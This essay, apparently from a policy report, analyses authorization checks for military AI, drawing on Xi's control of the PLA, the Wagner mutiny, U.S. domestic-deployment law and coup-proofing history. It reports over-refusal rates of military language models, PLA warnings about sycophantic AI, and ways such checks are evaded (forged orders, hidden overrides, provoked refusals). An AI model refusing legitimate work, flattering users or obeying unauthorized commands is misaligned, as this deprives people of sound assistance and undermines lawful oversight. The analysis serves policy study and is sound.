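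Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* traces how Xi Jinping has spent 13 years building the "Chairman Responsibility System", a set of rules that gives him the final say as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Troop operations and senior appointments need his approval, and he must sign every document issued in the commission's name. Vice chairmen need his signature even to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Software could enforce many of these rules by checking for the chairman's signature, for example before carrying out an order to move troops.

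Obeying the party has not always meant obeying its leader. Snape notes that for more than a third of the three decades before Xi took over, the party's leader did not chair the Central Military Commission. From 2002 to 2004, Hu Jintao was general secretary, but Jiang Zemin still commanded the army as the commission's chairman. AI built to obey the party would have needed a way to determine which of them spoke for it. Xi's doctrine removes this ambiguity by requiring the same person to hold both posts.

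The written rules also contained a smaller ambiguity. China has a party commission and a state commission whose members are nearly always the same, but the state appoints its commission four to six months after the party does. The constitution has given the state chairman final responsibility since 1982, while the party's charter did not mention a chairman's final responsibility until 2017. Snape asks what would have happened in a crisis during those months if the two commissions had had different chairmen. Anyone designing an authorization check for the PLA would have had to answer the same question.

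Mulvenon, writing in the *China Leadership Monitor*, interprets the system as part of Xi's effort to consolidate power. Snape agrees, but stresses that it also serves to get information up to the chairman and orders back down.

### Officers the ruler does not trust

These rules work only if officers follow them, and Xi has been removing officers unusually fast. The current purge began in the summer of 2023 in the Rocket Force, which controls China's ballistic missiles, according to Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters reporting. Defence Minister Li Shangfu lost his post that October. The Straits Times' *Xi's top general under probe in China's deepest military purge yet* reports that the purge then reached the commission. He Weidong and Miao Hua were purged in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced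 investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

China removed Zhang and Liu from the state commission on August 28, leaving only two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Those two are Xi and the officer in charge of discipline. News came in September that the Politburo had expelled Zhang and Liu from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

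*PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, accused Zhang and Liu of corruption and of seriously undermining the Chairman Responsibility System, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026). What they did is still unclear. Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks* concludes that the purges are meant less to fight corruption than to secure absolute political control.

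In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) cites an estimate that permanent appointees fill barely a fifth of the military's key leadership positions. Xi could refill the Central Military Commission at a single session of the party's Central Committee. He has not, so Lim infers that he either accepts the damage to readiness in exchange for loyalty or regards the commission as largely ceremonial.

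A ruler who trusts his officers so little has an obvious motive for wanting loyal machines, but there is much less evidence that Xi has acted on it. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests only that the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption in the high command persists. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) goes further, saying that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command and that the PLA may use AI as an alternative to its weak, inexperienced officers. However, the systems it discusses are for decision support, which may make up for a commander's inexperience but can't stop him from disobeying.

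### What China says about human control

Official Chinese publications say that people will stay in charge of military AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number asserting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects greater coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this assertion rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim identified the assertions by searching for key phrases, so the counts measure how often the newspaper takes this position, not what officers privately think.

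The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. One article preferred to have people plan and AI execute, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). That sounds like obedience to the commander, which is not necessarily what Xi needs. If the officer in the field has final authority over the AI, a disloyal officer can use it against Xi. Lim notes that defending the commander's prerogatives also protects the officer corps from encroachment by algorithms or political actors.

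Abroad, China has proposed a ban on some autonomous weapons, with a very narrow definition of which ones. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
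- It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper suggests banning systems that have all five characteristics, so a working off switch is enough to take a weapon out of the banned category. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control, can be suspended at any time, and complies with the law of war. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that this threshold leaves many weapons China is developing outside the ban, and that China kept to it through the 2025 talks. China's *Working paper* (2025) repeats general principles, such as "people centered" AI, without a new definition.

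None of the five characteristics concerns who may give orders. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said in 2026 that weapons "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. A drone would meet that demand whether it obeyed any human who controlled it or only Xi.

### What China is building

Procurement documents give a better idea of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for AI to support strategic decisions and tactical ones such as targeting. The Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick and colleagues also describes work on swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National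 Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports a request for a system that uses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

A request for a system does not prove that anyone has fielded it. Nouwens writes that outsiders lack the information to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and that PLA researchers themselves think AI-enabled battlefield command is a long way off.

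The closest thing to an authorization control in these accounts is Chinese scientists' decision to confine an AI commander to a laboratory. As background to that restriction, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* explains that only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA and that people retain command authority at headquarters. Confinement keeps the AI commander out of the chain of command entirely, so it doesn't test whether AI inside that chain would recognize a valid order.

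Evidence from 2025 and 2026 about loyalty controls is indirect. The party's rules, Xi's purges and the PLA's interest in AI are well documented, but they do not show whose authority a Chinese drone verifies before it takes off. It is reasonable to infer from Xi's treatment of his generals that he will want it to be his own.

### Russia and the Wagner mutiny

Vladimir Putin has faced open disobedience from an armed force. On June 23, 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the private military company Wagner, turned his fighters against the leaders of the defence ministry. By the next morning they held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, which helped run the war in Ukraine, and a column was driving towards Moscow. Wagner shot down several Russian aircraft, but Russian forces on the ground did little to stop the column. Prigozhin turned back that evening after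 Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later.

Two things went wrong for Putin in Wagner's mutiny, and preventing another would call for different kinds of AI. First, Wagner's fighters followed their own commander, Prigozhin. Fully obedient drones would have done the same, and only a check on his authority would have kept them from joining. Second, troops who might have stopped the column mostly stood aside. Drones under Putin's control would have attacked it if he had ordered them to.

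Russia's stated policy leaves room for both fully obedient AI and AI that checks authorization. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes a 2022 Russian working paper on the application of international law. Russia has argued in the UN talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. That position doesn't specify who should have control.

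In Ukraine, Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using AI on board. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but it is plausible because both sides jam each other's radio links and a drone that can find its own target is harder to stop. An observer can't tell from this autonomy whose orders the drone obeys. But a drone without a radio link can't receive permission from Moscow during flight, so any check on authority has to happen before launch or rely on something the drone already carries.

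The mutiny is good evidence of why Putin might want loyal AI, but it is not evidence that Russia has built any.

### Whether obedience makes a rival stronger

The objection's first premise, that rivals will field fully obedient AI, is plausible if it means AI that no independent court or legislature can stop. It is much less plausible if it means AI with no authorization checks at all, because the rulers of China and Russia both have reason to guard against their own commanders. Such checks can slow a rival's forces too, which matters for the objection's second premise, about fighting power.

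An obedient machine is useful to an army because it does not hesitate, desert or join a mutiny, and nobody has to persuade it that the war is worth fighting. It might also spare a ruler some of the damage he now does to his own army for fear of a coup, which researchers study as coup-proofing. Zhang and Liu were the commission's only remaining generals with combat experience, according to The Irish Times. A foreign military observer quoted by The Straits Times expects their successors to need years to gain comparable experience. If Xi had forces that could not turn against him, keeping able generals would be less risky for him.

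Forces that obey only Xi need a way to confirm that an order comes from him. Snape notes that the existing system of requesting instructions can create backlogs if too many requests go up. An AI force that waited for Xi's approval would have the same problem, and an enemy could make it worse by cutting communications with Beijing. Xi could approve a whole campaign in advance, which would take very little time, but the AI would then obey whoever ran the campaign, and Xi would again have to trust a general.

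How much a rival's own checks help a democracy depends on how much the democracy values a battlefield advantage. In the previous section's stag hunt, which uses invented numbers, protection at home is worth 3, a battlefield disadvantage is worth −5, and an advantage of the same size is worth 1. If the rival's checks on its generals hamper it three-fifths as much as authorization checks would hamper the democracy, the democracy's disadvantage from adopting checks shrinks to −2, so it gets 3 − 2 = 1. Fielding obedient AI instead would give it three-fifths of the advantage, or 0.6, so checks are now slightly better. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the advantage is worth 5, the democracy would still do better with obedient AI, because exploiting the rival's handicap would give it 3 and adopting checks would give it only 1.

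Obedience is also a military liability when the order is a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Fully obedient AI would not question an order based on a false alarm. An authorization check wouldn't necessarily help either, because a mistaken order can come from someone authorized to give it. The check helps mainly when it brings in another person who might notice the mistake, and Xi's system concentrates final approval in one man.

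The PLA has noticed part of this problem. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy*, a *PLA Daily* article warned that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, could distort assessments and validate choices users had already made. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a similar problem among PLA intelligence officers, who are often reluctant to give their leaders unfiltered assessments.

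Lim argues that the purges make this worse and that the problem will carry over into AI. If frightened officers exaggerate their units' readiness, decision-support systems that use those reports will give bad advice. Targeting systems that work from sensor data are much less exposed. New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows that officers misreport. Yet Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connected political pressure to misreport with the quality of data for military AI. He acknowledges that its writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

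The false reports come from fear and would also mislead AI that checked authorization, so they are a weaker argument against obedient AI than they may seem. Snape also notes that Xi's system includes channels for verifying information, though outsiders cannot tell how well they work. The problem specific to obedient AI is that it removes lower-ranking officers who know a report is false and might delay carrying out an order based on it.

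Fully obedient AI could also make it easier for someone to seize control of an army. Prigozhin held the headquarters in Rostov, but he did not gain command of the Russian army in Ukraine, because its officers and soldiers did not start taking his orders. If the army had consisted of AI that obeyed any order from that headquarters, he might have commanded a large part of it within hours. A check for Putin's personal approval would have prevented this, but anyone who stole his credentials could then have commanded the AI, and an engineer with a hidden override could have done so without them.

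A force that obeys one person is also vulnerable if he dies or falls ill. China's Central Military Commission has only one active member besides Xi, a career discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. If a ruler requires several people to approve an order, no single theft or death decides who commands the army, but those people could then refuse him.

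## Whether checks on domestic use weaken a state abroad

The objection from rivals assumes that authorization checks reduce fighting power. A domestic-use check looks like an exception because it does not restrict orders against foreign targets. If the check never affects a foreign mission, it does not reduce fighting power abroad. Under the adoption condition, a state should then adopt it even if it gives only a little protection at home.

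A domestic-use check lets AI act at home once the right body has approved. Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule, under which AI weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could operate in foreign countries, but at home they could fight only foreign invaders and other AI systems. If people at home took up arms, the human army would have to deal with them alone. Both rules work only if the AI can tell a domestic order from a foreign one, and Forethought warns that a ban on domestic use could have dangerous edge cases.

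### How American law separates home from abroad

The United States has had a rule of this kind for its human forces since 1878. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to willfully use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The current text, in the United States Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), sets a penalty of up to two years in prison.

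Whether the Posse Comitatus Act forbids a use of soldiers depends on its purpose as well as its location. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, the Act probably applies only inside the United States, and even there soldiers do not violate it when they act for a military purpose. They do violate it when they perform the tasks of civil government, or when they subject citizens to military power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, or compulsory". A paper from the Oregon Legislature describes a companion statute that is easier to apply. It requires the secretary of defense to forbid troops from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law allows it. An AI could recognize an arrest more reliably than it could recognize "executing the laws", the broader activity that the Act restricts.

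The United States fought both world wars with the Posse Comitatus Act in force, which is some evidence that limits on using an army at home need not hamper it abroad. But soldiers could see for themselves which country they were in, and an AI has to be given some way to tell. The Act is also rather weak at home, so it is not a good guide to how much a stronger rule would hamper a military. The Congressional Research Service counts only a handful of prosecutions and attributes compliance mostly to the military's own restraint, which AI lacks unless someone builds it in.

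Software that copied the Posse Comitatus Act would also copy its gaps. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* notes that the Act does not cover the Coast Guard or National Guard troops under a governor's command. Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), a summary of a discussion among former government lawyers and officials, reports that Guard troops went to Memphis and New Orleans to deal with crime, under state control and with the support of Republican governors. If AI used the same test, a president could have drones patrol a city by finding a friendly governor to command them. It would be safer to base the check on whom the AI is acting against, regardless of who commands it.

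### Foreign missions misread as domestic

Before AI can check whether a domestic order is authorized, it has to recognize the order as domestic, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's AI receives orders for 100,000 foreign missions in a year of war, misreads 0.1% of them as domestic, and holds those 100 missions. If a second authority, such as a duty officer with access to the mission files, releases 90 of them in time, the state loses the other 10. It would then lose one mission in 10,000 to these mistakes, which is probably fewer than it loses to bad weather.

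Delay adds very little to this. Software can classify most orders in a fraction of a second, so only the 100 held missions wait for a person. The 10 losses already include any missions that the officer released too late.

If the officer who releases held missions works for the president and can release anything, the president can get around the check by having him certify that parliament is a foreign target. To prevent this, the officer should only have the power to confirm that a target is foreign, and the legislature should receive a record of each release.

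Losing one mission in 10,000 would be negligible if the mistakes came at random, but an enemy would try to cause them all at once. Suppose 1,000 of the year's missions fall on the first night of the war, and the enemy has learned what makes the AI treat a mission as domestic and triggers the check in 400 of them. The duty officer, who is used to about two cases a week, clears 40 before the targets move. The state loses the other 360 missions, more than a third of the night's total. Its losses for the whole year are still below 0.4%, so the annual average would hardly show that the check had helped to lose the war.

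Tests of language models on military questions suggest how far an average can mislead. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Each question had a correct answer in official doctrine, so every refusal was a mistake. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic, legitimate queries that a model was likely to refuse, and the worst model refused 98.2% of them.

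Some models took both tests:

| Model | Refusals, questions from doctrine | Refusals, queries chosen to provoke them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 94.7% |

Part of the gap comes from the format, since picking one of three answers is a smaller step than answering an open request. Johns and colleagues had also removed violent content from their questions. FitzGerald and colleagues work for a company that develops military models, which gives them an interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. The models in both tests refused because their safety training had made them avoid certain subjects. None of them was checking who had authority to give an order, so neither test measures how often an authorization check would misjudge a mission. The tests are still relevant to such checks because they show that a model can refuse almost nothing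 on average but almost everything in cases chosen to provoke refusals. Even the few refusals that Johns and colleagues found tended to concern high-consequence matters, such as when troops may open fire.

A state can remove most of this weakness by leaving less to the model's judgement. Ordinary software can compare a target's coordinates with the state's borders and let missions against targets well outside them skip the check. An enemy could not provoke a refusal in those missions by disguising a target, although he might still try to falsify the coordinates. The remaining mistakes would involve places near the border, ships at sea and the state's own citizens abroad. The last group needs an exception, because a president could otherwise have a drone kill a rival while she was in another country. A short list of protected people, such as legislators, judges and candidates, would cover the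 most dangerous cases without requiring the check for every foreign mission.

### Forces and cyber tools that serve both purposes

Location is much less useful in cyber operations. A foreign intelligence service may attack through computers it has hijacked in the defender's own country, and shutting it out can mean breaking into citizens' machines. The same AI might search a power company's network for weaknesses to repair or to exploit. Forethought points out that it may therefore be hard to train AI to help with defence but not attack. It sees a similar difficulty in letting a government hack foreign adversaries while making it hard to turn the same tools on its own people. It proposes extensive monitoring, in which several people, assisted by AI, review what the tools do.

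Reviewing an AI's actions afterward barely slows operations, but it doesn't stop the first misuse. Requiring approval beforehand would stop it, but would also delay some urgent operations against foreign intruders. A state could let AI block hostile traffic and isolate infected government machines immediately, but require a warrant before it reads a citizen's files. This would still hamper some foreign operations, because the fastest way to trace an intruder may be through those files. Checks on domestic use therefore do weaken a state's cyber operations, probably more than they weaken its drone and missile operations.

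Physical forces have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the imaginary republic, the defeated president ordered armed drones to positions over parliament. A loyal president would give the same order if enemy missiles were heading for the capital. The AI can't tell the two orders apart by location or equipment, but it can limit the drones to shooting at missiles and aircraft, so that they can protect parliament without being able to attack the people inside it.

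### Enemies on home soil

A check on domestic use hinders a state most when a foreign war reaches its own territory. An ordinary invasion is the easier case, because foreign soldiers are not part of the state's population and attacking them at home does not by itself trigger the check. Citizens may die in the fighting, but a conduct check covers harm to bystanders. Sabotage and terrorism are harder cases, because the attackers may be citizens, wear no uniform and have bought their weapons locally.

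In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that it had hidden in trucks inside Russia. Suppose that foreign agents do the same to a state with a domestic-use check, releasing several hundred drones from a car park near an air base. The launch site is inside the country, the truck has local number plates and one of the agents is a citizen. If the check treated everything on home soil as domestic, it would hold back the defending drones until the legislature had confirmed an emergency, and by then the attackers would have hit the bombers on the base. People could not solve this problem by approving each shot themselves. A CNAS (2026) analysis of military AI predicts that swarms will overwhelm human defenders' ability to respond.

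The state can avoid most of this disadvantage by separating the defence into several orders. Shooting down armed drones in flight is an attack on machines, which even Forethought's hard line would permit. Finding and arresting the agents is an action against people, but the police can do that with a warrant over the following hours. Destroying the truck before it releases a second wave is harder, because people may be in or near it, and the state might lose its bombers while waiting for approval. The legislature could approve such strikes in advance, limited to a few hundred metres around listed bases and to the minutes after an attack begins. Outside those limits, the state would have to accept the risk of waiting.

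A ruler could misuse each of these exceptions. If AI may destroy hostile machines at home, a president might declare the drones that guard parliament hostile, so the exception has to exclude machines registered to other state institutions. The word "invasion" is even easier to abuse. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, observes that President Trump's use of the term would presumably cover migrants who cross the southern border to seek asylum. The law that bars troops from polling places makes an exception for repelling armed enemies of the United States, and a participant in the Brookings discussion worried that an administration might cite terrorism or foreign interference to get around the law. An exception that depends on something sensors can detect, such as a missile in flight, is safer than one that depends on an official's description of the situation.

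### Forged authority and a broken chain of command

An enemy might try to forge the authorization. Fully obedient AI is no safer, since a thief with its controller's credentials can order it to do anything. With a domestic-use check, the thief would also need a confirmed declaration before he could turn the drones on the population, so the check makes a state safer against false orders to attack at home.

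A domestic-use check does give an enemy a new way to cause refusals. An enemy who cannot forge an emergency declaration might forge its cancellation, or destroy the register where the AI looks for it. If the AI stops all operations when it cannot reach the register, the enemy can halt the whole army. If it stops only domestic operations, the forces at the front keep fighting, and the enemy gains only when also attacking inside the country. A domestic-use check should therefore not be able to stop a mission that the AI has already identified as foreign.

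If a strike on the capital kills the president and half the legislature, the AI also has to determine who is in charge. It needs a list of successors, stored where the strike can't destroy it, and some way to confirm that the people higher on the list are dead or out of reach. If the list is short, there may be nobody left to authorize anything, but if it is long, a junior minister might take command by claiming that his superiors are dead. Human governments face the same choice, but human officers can call each other and judge whether the minister is lying.

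The domestic-use check also adds less trouble here than one might expect. A force without the check still needs to know who may order an attack abroad. The check adds only the question of who may approve the use of AI at home while the legislature is unable to meet. In American law, the Insurrection Act already has a fallback for that situation. Its section on helping a state put down a rebellion requires a request from the state's legislature, or from its governor if the legislature cannot be convened.

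An enemy could also attack while two people claim the presidency after a disputed election. AI with a domestic-use check could refuse to act at home for either claimant while still following the military's standing orders for defence. Fully obedient AI would serve whichever claimant took control of it first, which would give both a reason to rush. Someone still has to settle the dispute, however, and Forethought finds a danger in each way of telling the AI whom to believe. If the AI defers completely to a committee or a court, the members could use it to seize power themselves. If it relies on its own reading of the law, someone may find a loophole.

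### The expense of building and testing

Finding these cases before an enemy or a president does would be expensive. Forethought recommends devoting an extremely large amount of effort and computing power to searching for them, including absurd and unrealistic ones. It also recommends that many independent groups test military AI before anyone deploys it.

If a state spends 10 billion a year on military AI and 2% of that goes on the check, a rival with the same budget has 200 million more to spend on weapons. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the expense may be a larger routine disadvantage than misread missions, which came to a hundredth of one percent in the earlier example. However, the software only has to be developed once and can then be copied to every drone. The state would also have to do some of the testing anyway, because its army needs drones that can recognize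 its borders and commanders.

Testing can also postpone deployment, and a year's delay might matter a great deal if a rival is about to attack. Forethought also worries that overly cautious rules impose larger burdens, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for a leader who wants more power to remove.

### Cheap checks and strong checks

A state could avoid nearly all these disadvantages by having the AI accept the executive's own reading of the law. The Insurrection Act, the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, shows how little such a check might require. Two of its central provisions, quoted in WSOC-TV's *What is the Insurrection Act?* (2026), begin with the words "Whenever the President considers". One of them requires him to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home. An AI that checked only for the required formalities would look for that proclamation and,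 if it found one, let the drones take off.

This check would barely hinder a state at war, because a president facing real saboteurs can sign a proclamation in a minute. It would stop a colonel acting on his own, and perhaps a hacker who could not produce the president's signature, but it would do very little to stop the president. The Brennan Center calls the Insurrection Act by far the most dangerous exception to a law that is already "riddled with exceptions, loopholes, and ambiguities".

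*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* arrives at the same problem from the contracts that AI companies sign with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". The essay argues that this permits nearly everything, because few military uses of AI are clearly illegal and a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach the contract. OpenAI's contract bars domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law permit, which leaves the way through the Insurrection Act open. The essay lists uses that a government lawyer could defend, even though its author thinks many such arguments are wrong. The table applies a cheap check and a strong one to three of them:

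| Arguably lawful use | If the AI accepts the executive's reading | If another body must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Drones wait in every country and kill its leader if they judge that this serves the United States | A domestic-use check does not apply, and a war-initiation check lets them attack | A war-initiation check holds them until the legislature votes |
| Armed drones inside the United States attack whatever the president calls an invasion | They attack | They wait until a court or the legislature agrees that it is an invasion |
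| AI uses commercial databases and drones to profile every undocumented immigrant | It compiles the profiles | It waits for a judge |

According to the essay, putting nuclear weapons on the first group of drones would not change the legal position. These systems would also be hard to challenge in court before they were used, because a judge might find that nobody had yet suffered an injury, or that the dispute was a political question that courts do not decide. The essay concludes that restrictions should be procedural and should not just repeat existing law. Under its proposal, AI companies could review new uses and withdraw their products, and people would have a meaningful part in decisions by autonomous weapons. An authorization check that requires a second body's approval is also procedural, but it gives the decision to a public institution instead of a supplier.

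Courts do not always defer to the president as much as the simple check would. In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court rejected the theory under which the administration had taken control of National Guard troops for Chicago and other cities. In October 2026, a federal appeals court held that the earlier takeover of the Guard in Los Angeles was illegal, as Somin (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*. Neither case settles how far courts would defer to a president who invoked the Insurrection Act itself. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought a court might be reluctant to second-guess him because the Act's text is so broad. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that judges must look at how the Act changed over time. On that basis, he would grant the president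 broad deference under only one of the Act's four triggers, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026).

AI could follow court rulings as they are issued, but rulings may come late. CBS News' *President Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Chicago and Illinois* reports that a judge blocked the Chicago deployment within days of the state's lawsuit. The appeals court's decision on the Los Angeles deployment took more than a year. A coup carried out by drones might be over in an afternoon, so a strong check has to require approval before the drones take off.

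American law once worked that way. The Congressional Research Service recounts that under the Calling Forth Act of 1792, a president could call out the militia against people obstructing federal law only after a federal judge had notified him that the courts and marshals could not cope. His power lasted 30 days. Even with these strong checks on domestic use, George Washington assembled about 15,000 men under the Act against the Whiskey Rebellion, an armed revolt over a tax on spirits. When the Act expired, Congress passed nearly the same law again but no longer required the judge's finding.

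Strengthening a check on domestic use adds very little to the difficulty it causes abroad. Requiring three signatures instead of one does not change how many foreign missions the AI mistakes for domestic ones, or how the duty officer releases them. The added difficulty arises at home, when a foreign enemy is already inside the country and a judge or legislature has to approve before AI can act against people. A state could reduce this difficulty by letting AI act for a few hours on the president's word alone, but that is long enough to arrest a parliament. The exception would therefore have to exclude parliament, the courts and the election commission, so that AI could never act against their members without a second approval.

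### Checks that do reach foreign operations

War-initiation checks and conduct checks apply to foreign operations by design, so a state cannot avoid the disadvantage they create by separating domestic from foreign use more precisely. A war-initiation check would delay a first strike and could rule out a covert raid, since a parliamentary debate would make the raid public. A check that applied the US executive's own legal test for using force without Congress would hinder the state less, but it would be nearly worthless because the AI would rarely refuse to start a war. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, the former CIA lawyer calls that test "laughably toothless" and writes that courts show little interest in enforcing limits on a president's war powers.

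A conduct check applies to every attack, so its mistakes add up. If it wrongly refused 1.7% of 100,000 lawful attacks, the highest rate in the tests by Johns and colleagues, it would hold up 1,700. Even if a second authority released 90% of those in time, the state would lose 170 missions, compared with 10 in the earlier example. The real figure could be higher, because a conduct check requires difficult judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The best models in those tests answered only about 95% of the questions correctly, and models generally did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. Most attacks raise no hard legal question, but the tests left out enemy deception and disrupted communications. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checking system that passes uncertain cases to a person, but a pilot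 under fire may not have time to wait for a decision.

A conduct check also benefits a state differently from a domestic-use check. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical drone in the role of Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed at My Lai during the 1968 massacre and tried to stop the soldiers from killing villagers. A conduct check would do less, since it would only keep the drone from joining in. It could still save many lives, mostly those of foreign civilians, but it would do little to prevent a coup at home. A state that wants protection against its own leaders and fears a stronger rival could therefore adopt a domestic-use check first and leave compliance with the law of war to human commanders.

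## What accountable and coup-proofed armies show about fighting power

No state has fought a war with AI that checks authorization, so the closest evidence on how such checks affect fighting power comes from human armies. Democracies place their soldiers under courts and legislatures, and they have won many of their wars. Dictators who fear a coup keep control by other means, and their armies have often fought worse than expected for their size and weapons. Supporters of authorization checks can argue from the democracies' record that legal control does not weaken an army. Opponents can reply that dictators' armies fight badly because their rulers cannot trust the people in them, and that obedient AI would solve this problem.

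### How a ruler weakens his own army

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) defines the practice as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and studies it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Asad's methods kept him in office but made his army less useful in war.

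One method is to create a second armed force near the capital, under people the ruler trusts, to stop the regular army if it rebels. Asad put his brother in command of such a force. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, describes two drawbacks. The second force takes resources from the regular army, and dividing the military makes it harder for units to coordinate. The ruler wants coordination to be hard for conspirators, but this also hinders commanders in battle.

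When Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, each had just received several hundred Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave them to two reserve divisions and Asad's Republican Guard. The three Syrian divisions that opened the offensive had surprise and a careful plan, but not the best equipment. The Guard later entered a battle between whole divisions as a single brigade, and seems to have lost many of its T-62s in one attack by two battalions. According to Quinlivan, better weapons, pay and training can make units like the Guard better than regular ones, but the state may not have them in the right place when it needs them.

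*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) explains several coup-proofing methods in terms of what an officer would need to stage a coup. An officer who can win battles can also plan a conspiracy, and his troops may follow him. A ruler who fears coups therefore promotes officers for loyalty and sometimes removes officers for being competent. Realistic training improves skills that plotters could use and gives them an excuse to move armed units, so the ruler restricts exercises, especially near the capital. He requires headquarters to approve even tactical decisions and moves officers to new posts before they form bonds with their troops. He also limits communication between officers, since they could use it to plot. Officers become reluctant to report bad news to their superiors.

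These measures make each other worse. A commander chosen for his loyalty leads a unit that has never practised a large attack. When the enemy does something unexpected, he has to ask permission to respond, and the people he asks have only the reports that frightened officers were willing to send.

Quinlivan thinks rulers encourage technical skill, partly because a skilled officer can see how many units a coup would require and how easily the security services could discover the plan. But Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups hold military skill back. They disagree partly about what counts as skill. Quinlivan's three countries all had cadet academies and staff colleges, but a ruler can send an officer to staff college and still never let his division practise near the capital.

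### Comparing armies with similar resources

Many things besides coup-proofing affect how an army fights, so Talmadge compares armies that were otherwise alike. North and South Vietnam had populations of about the same size, similar levels of economic development and a shared colonial history. Politicians also interfered heavily in both armies.

South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their officers. Soldiers attempted a coup against President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a coup overthrew him in 1963. Later leaders had taken part in plots. Diem bypassed the general staff and sent orders directly from the palace to corps and division commanders. He and his successor Nguyen Van Thieu kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, marines and rangers, so that they could use one against another. Under Diem, informers were so common on senior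 commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staff. In the first half of 1969, 66% of the South's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more.

The North's Communist Party controlled its army just as closely and placed political officers even in small units. But the senior generals were party leaders and the country had no history of coups, so the party did not need to keep its officers incompetent. The party trained units for large operations, let military commanders overrule political officers in combat, and held sessions in which soldiers discussed what had gone wrong. The army therefore had considerable fighting power under strict political control, although no independent court or legislature held it to account.

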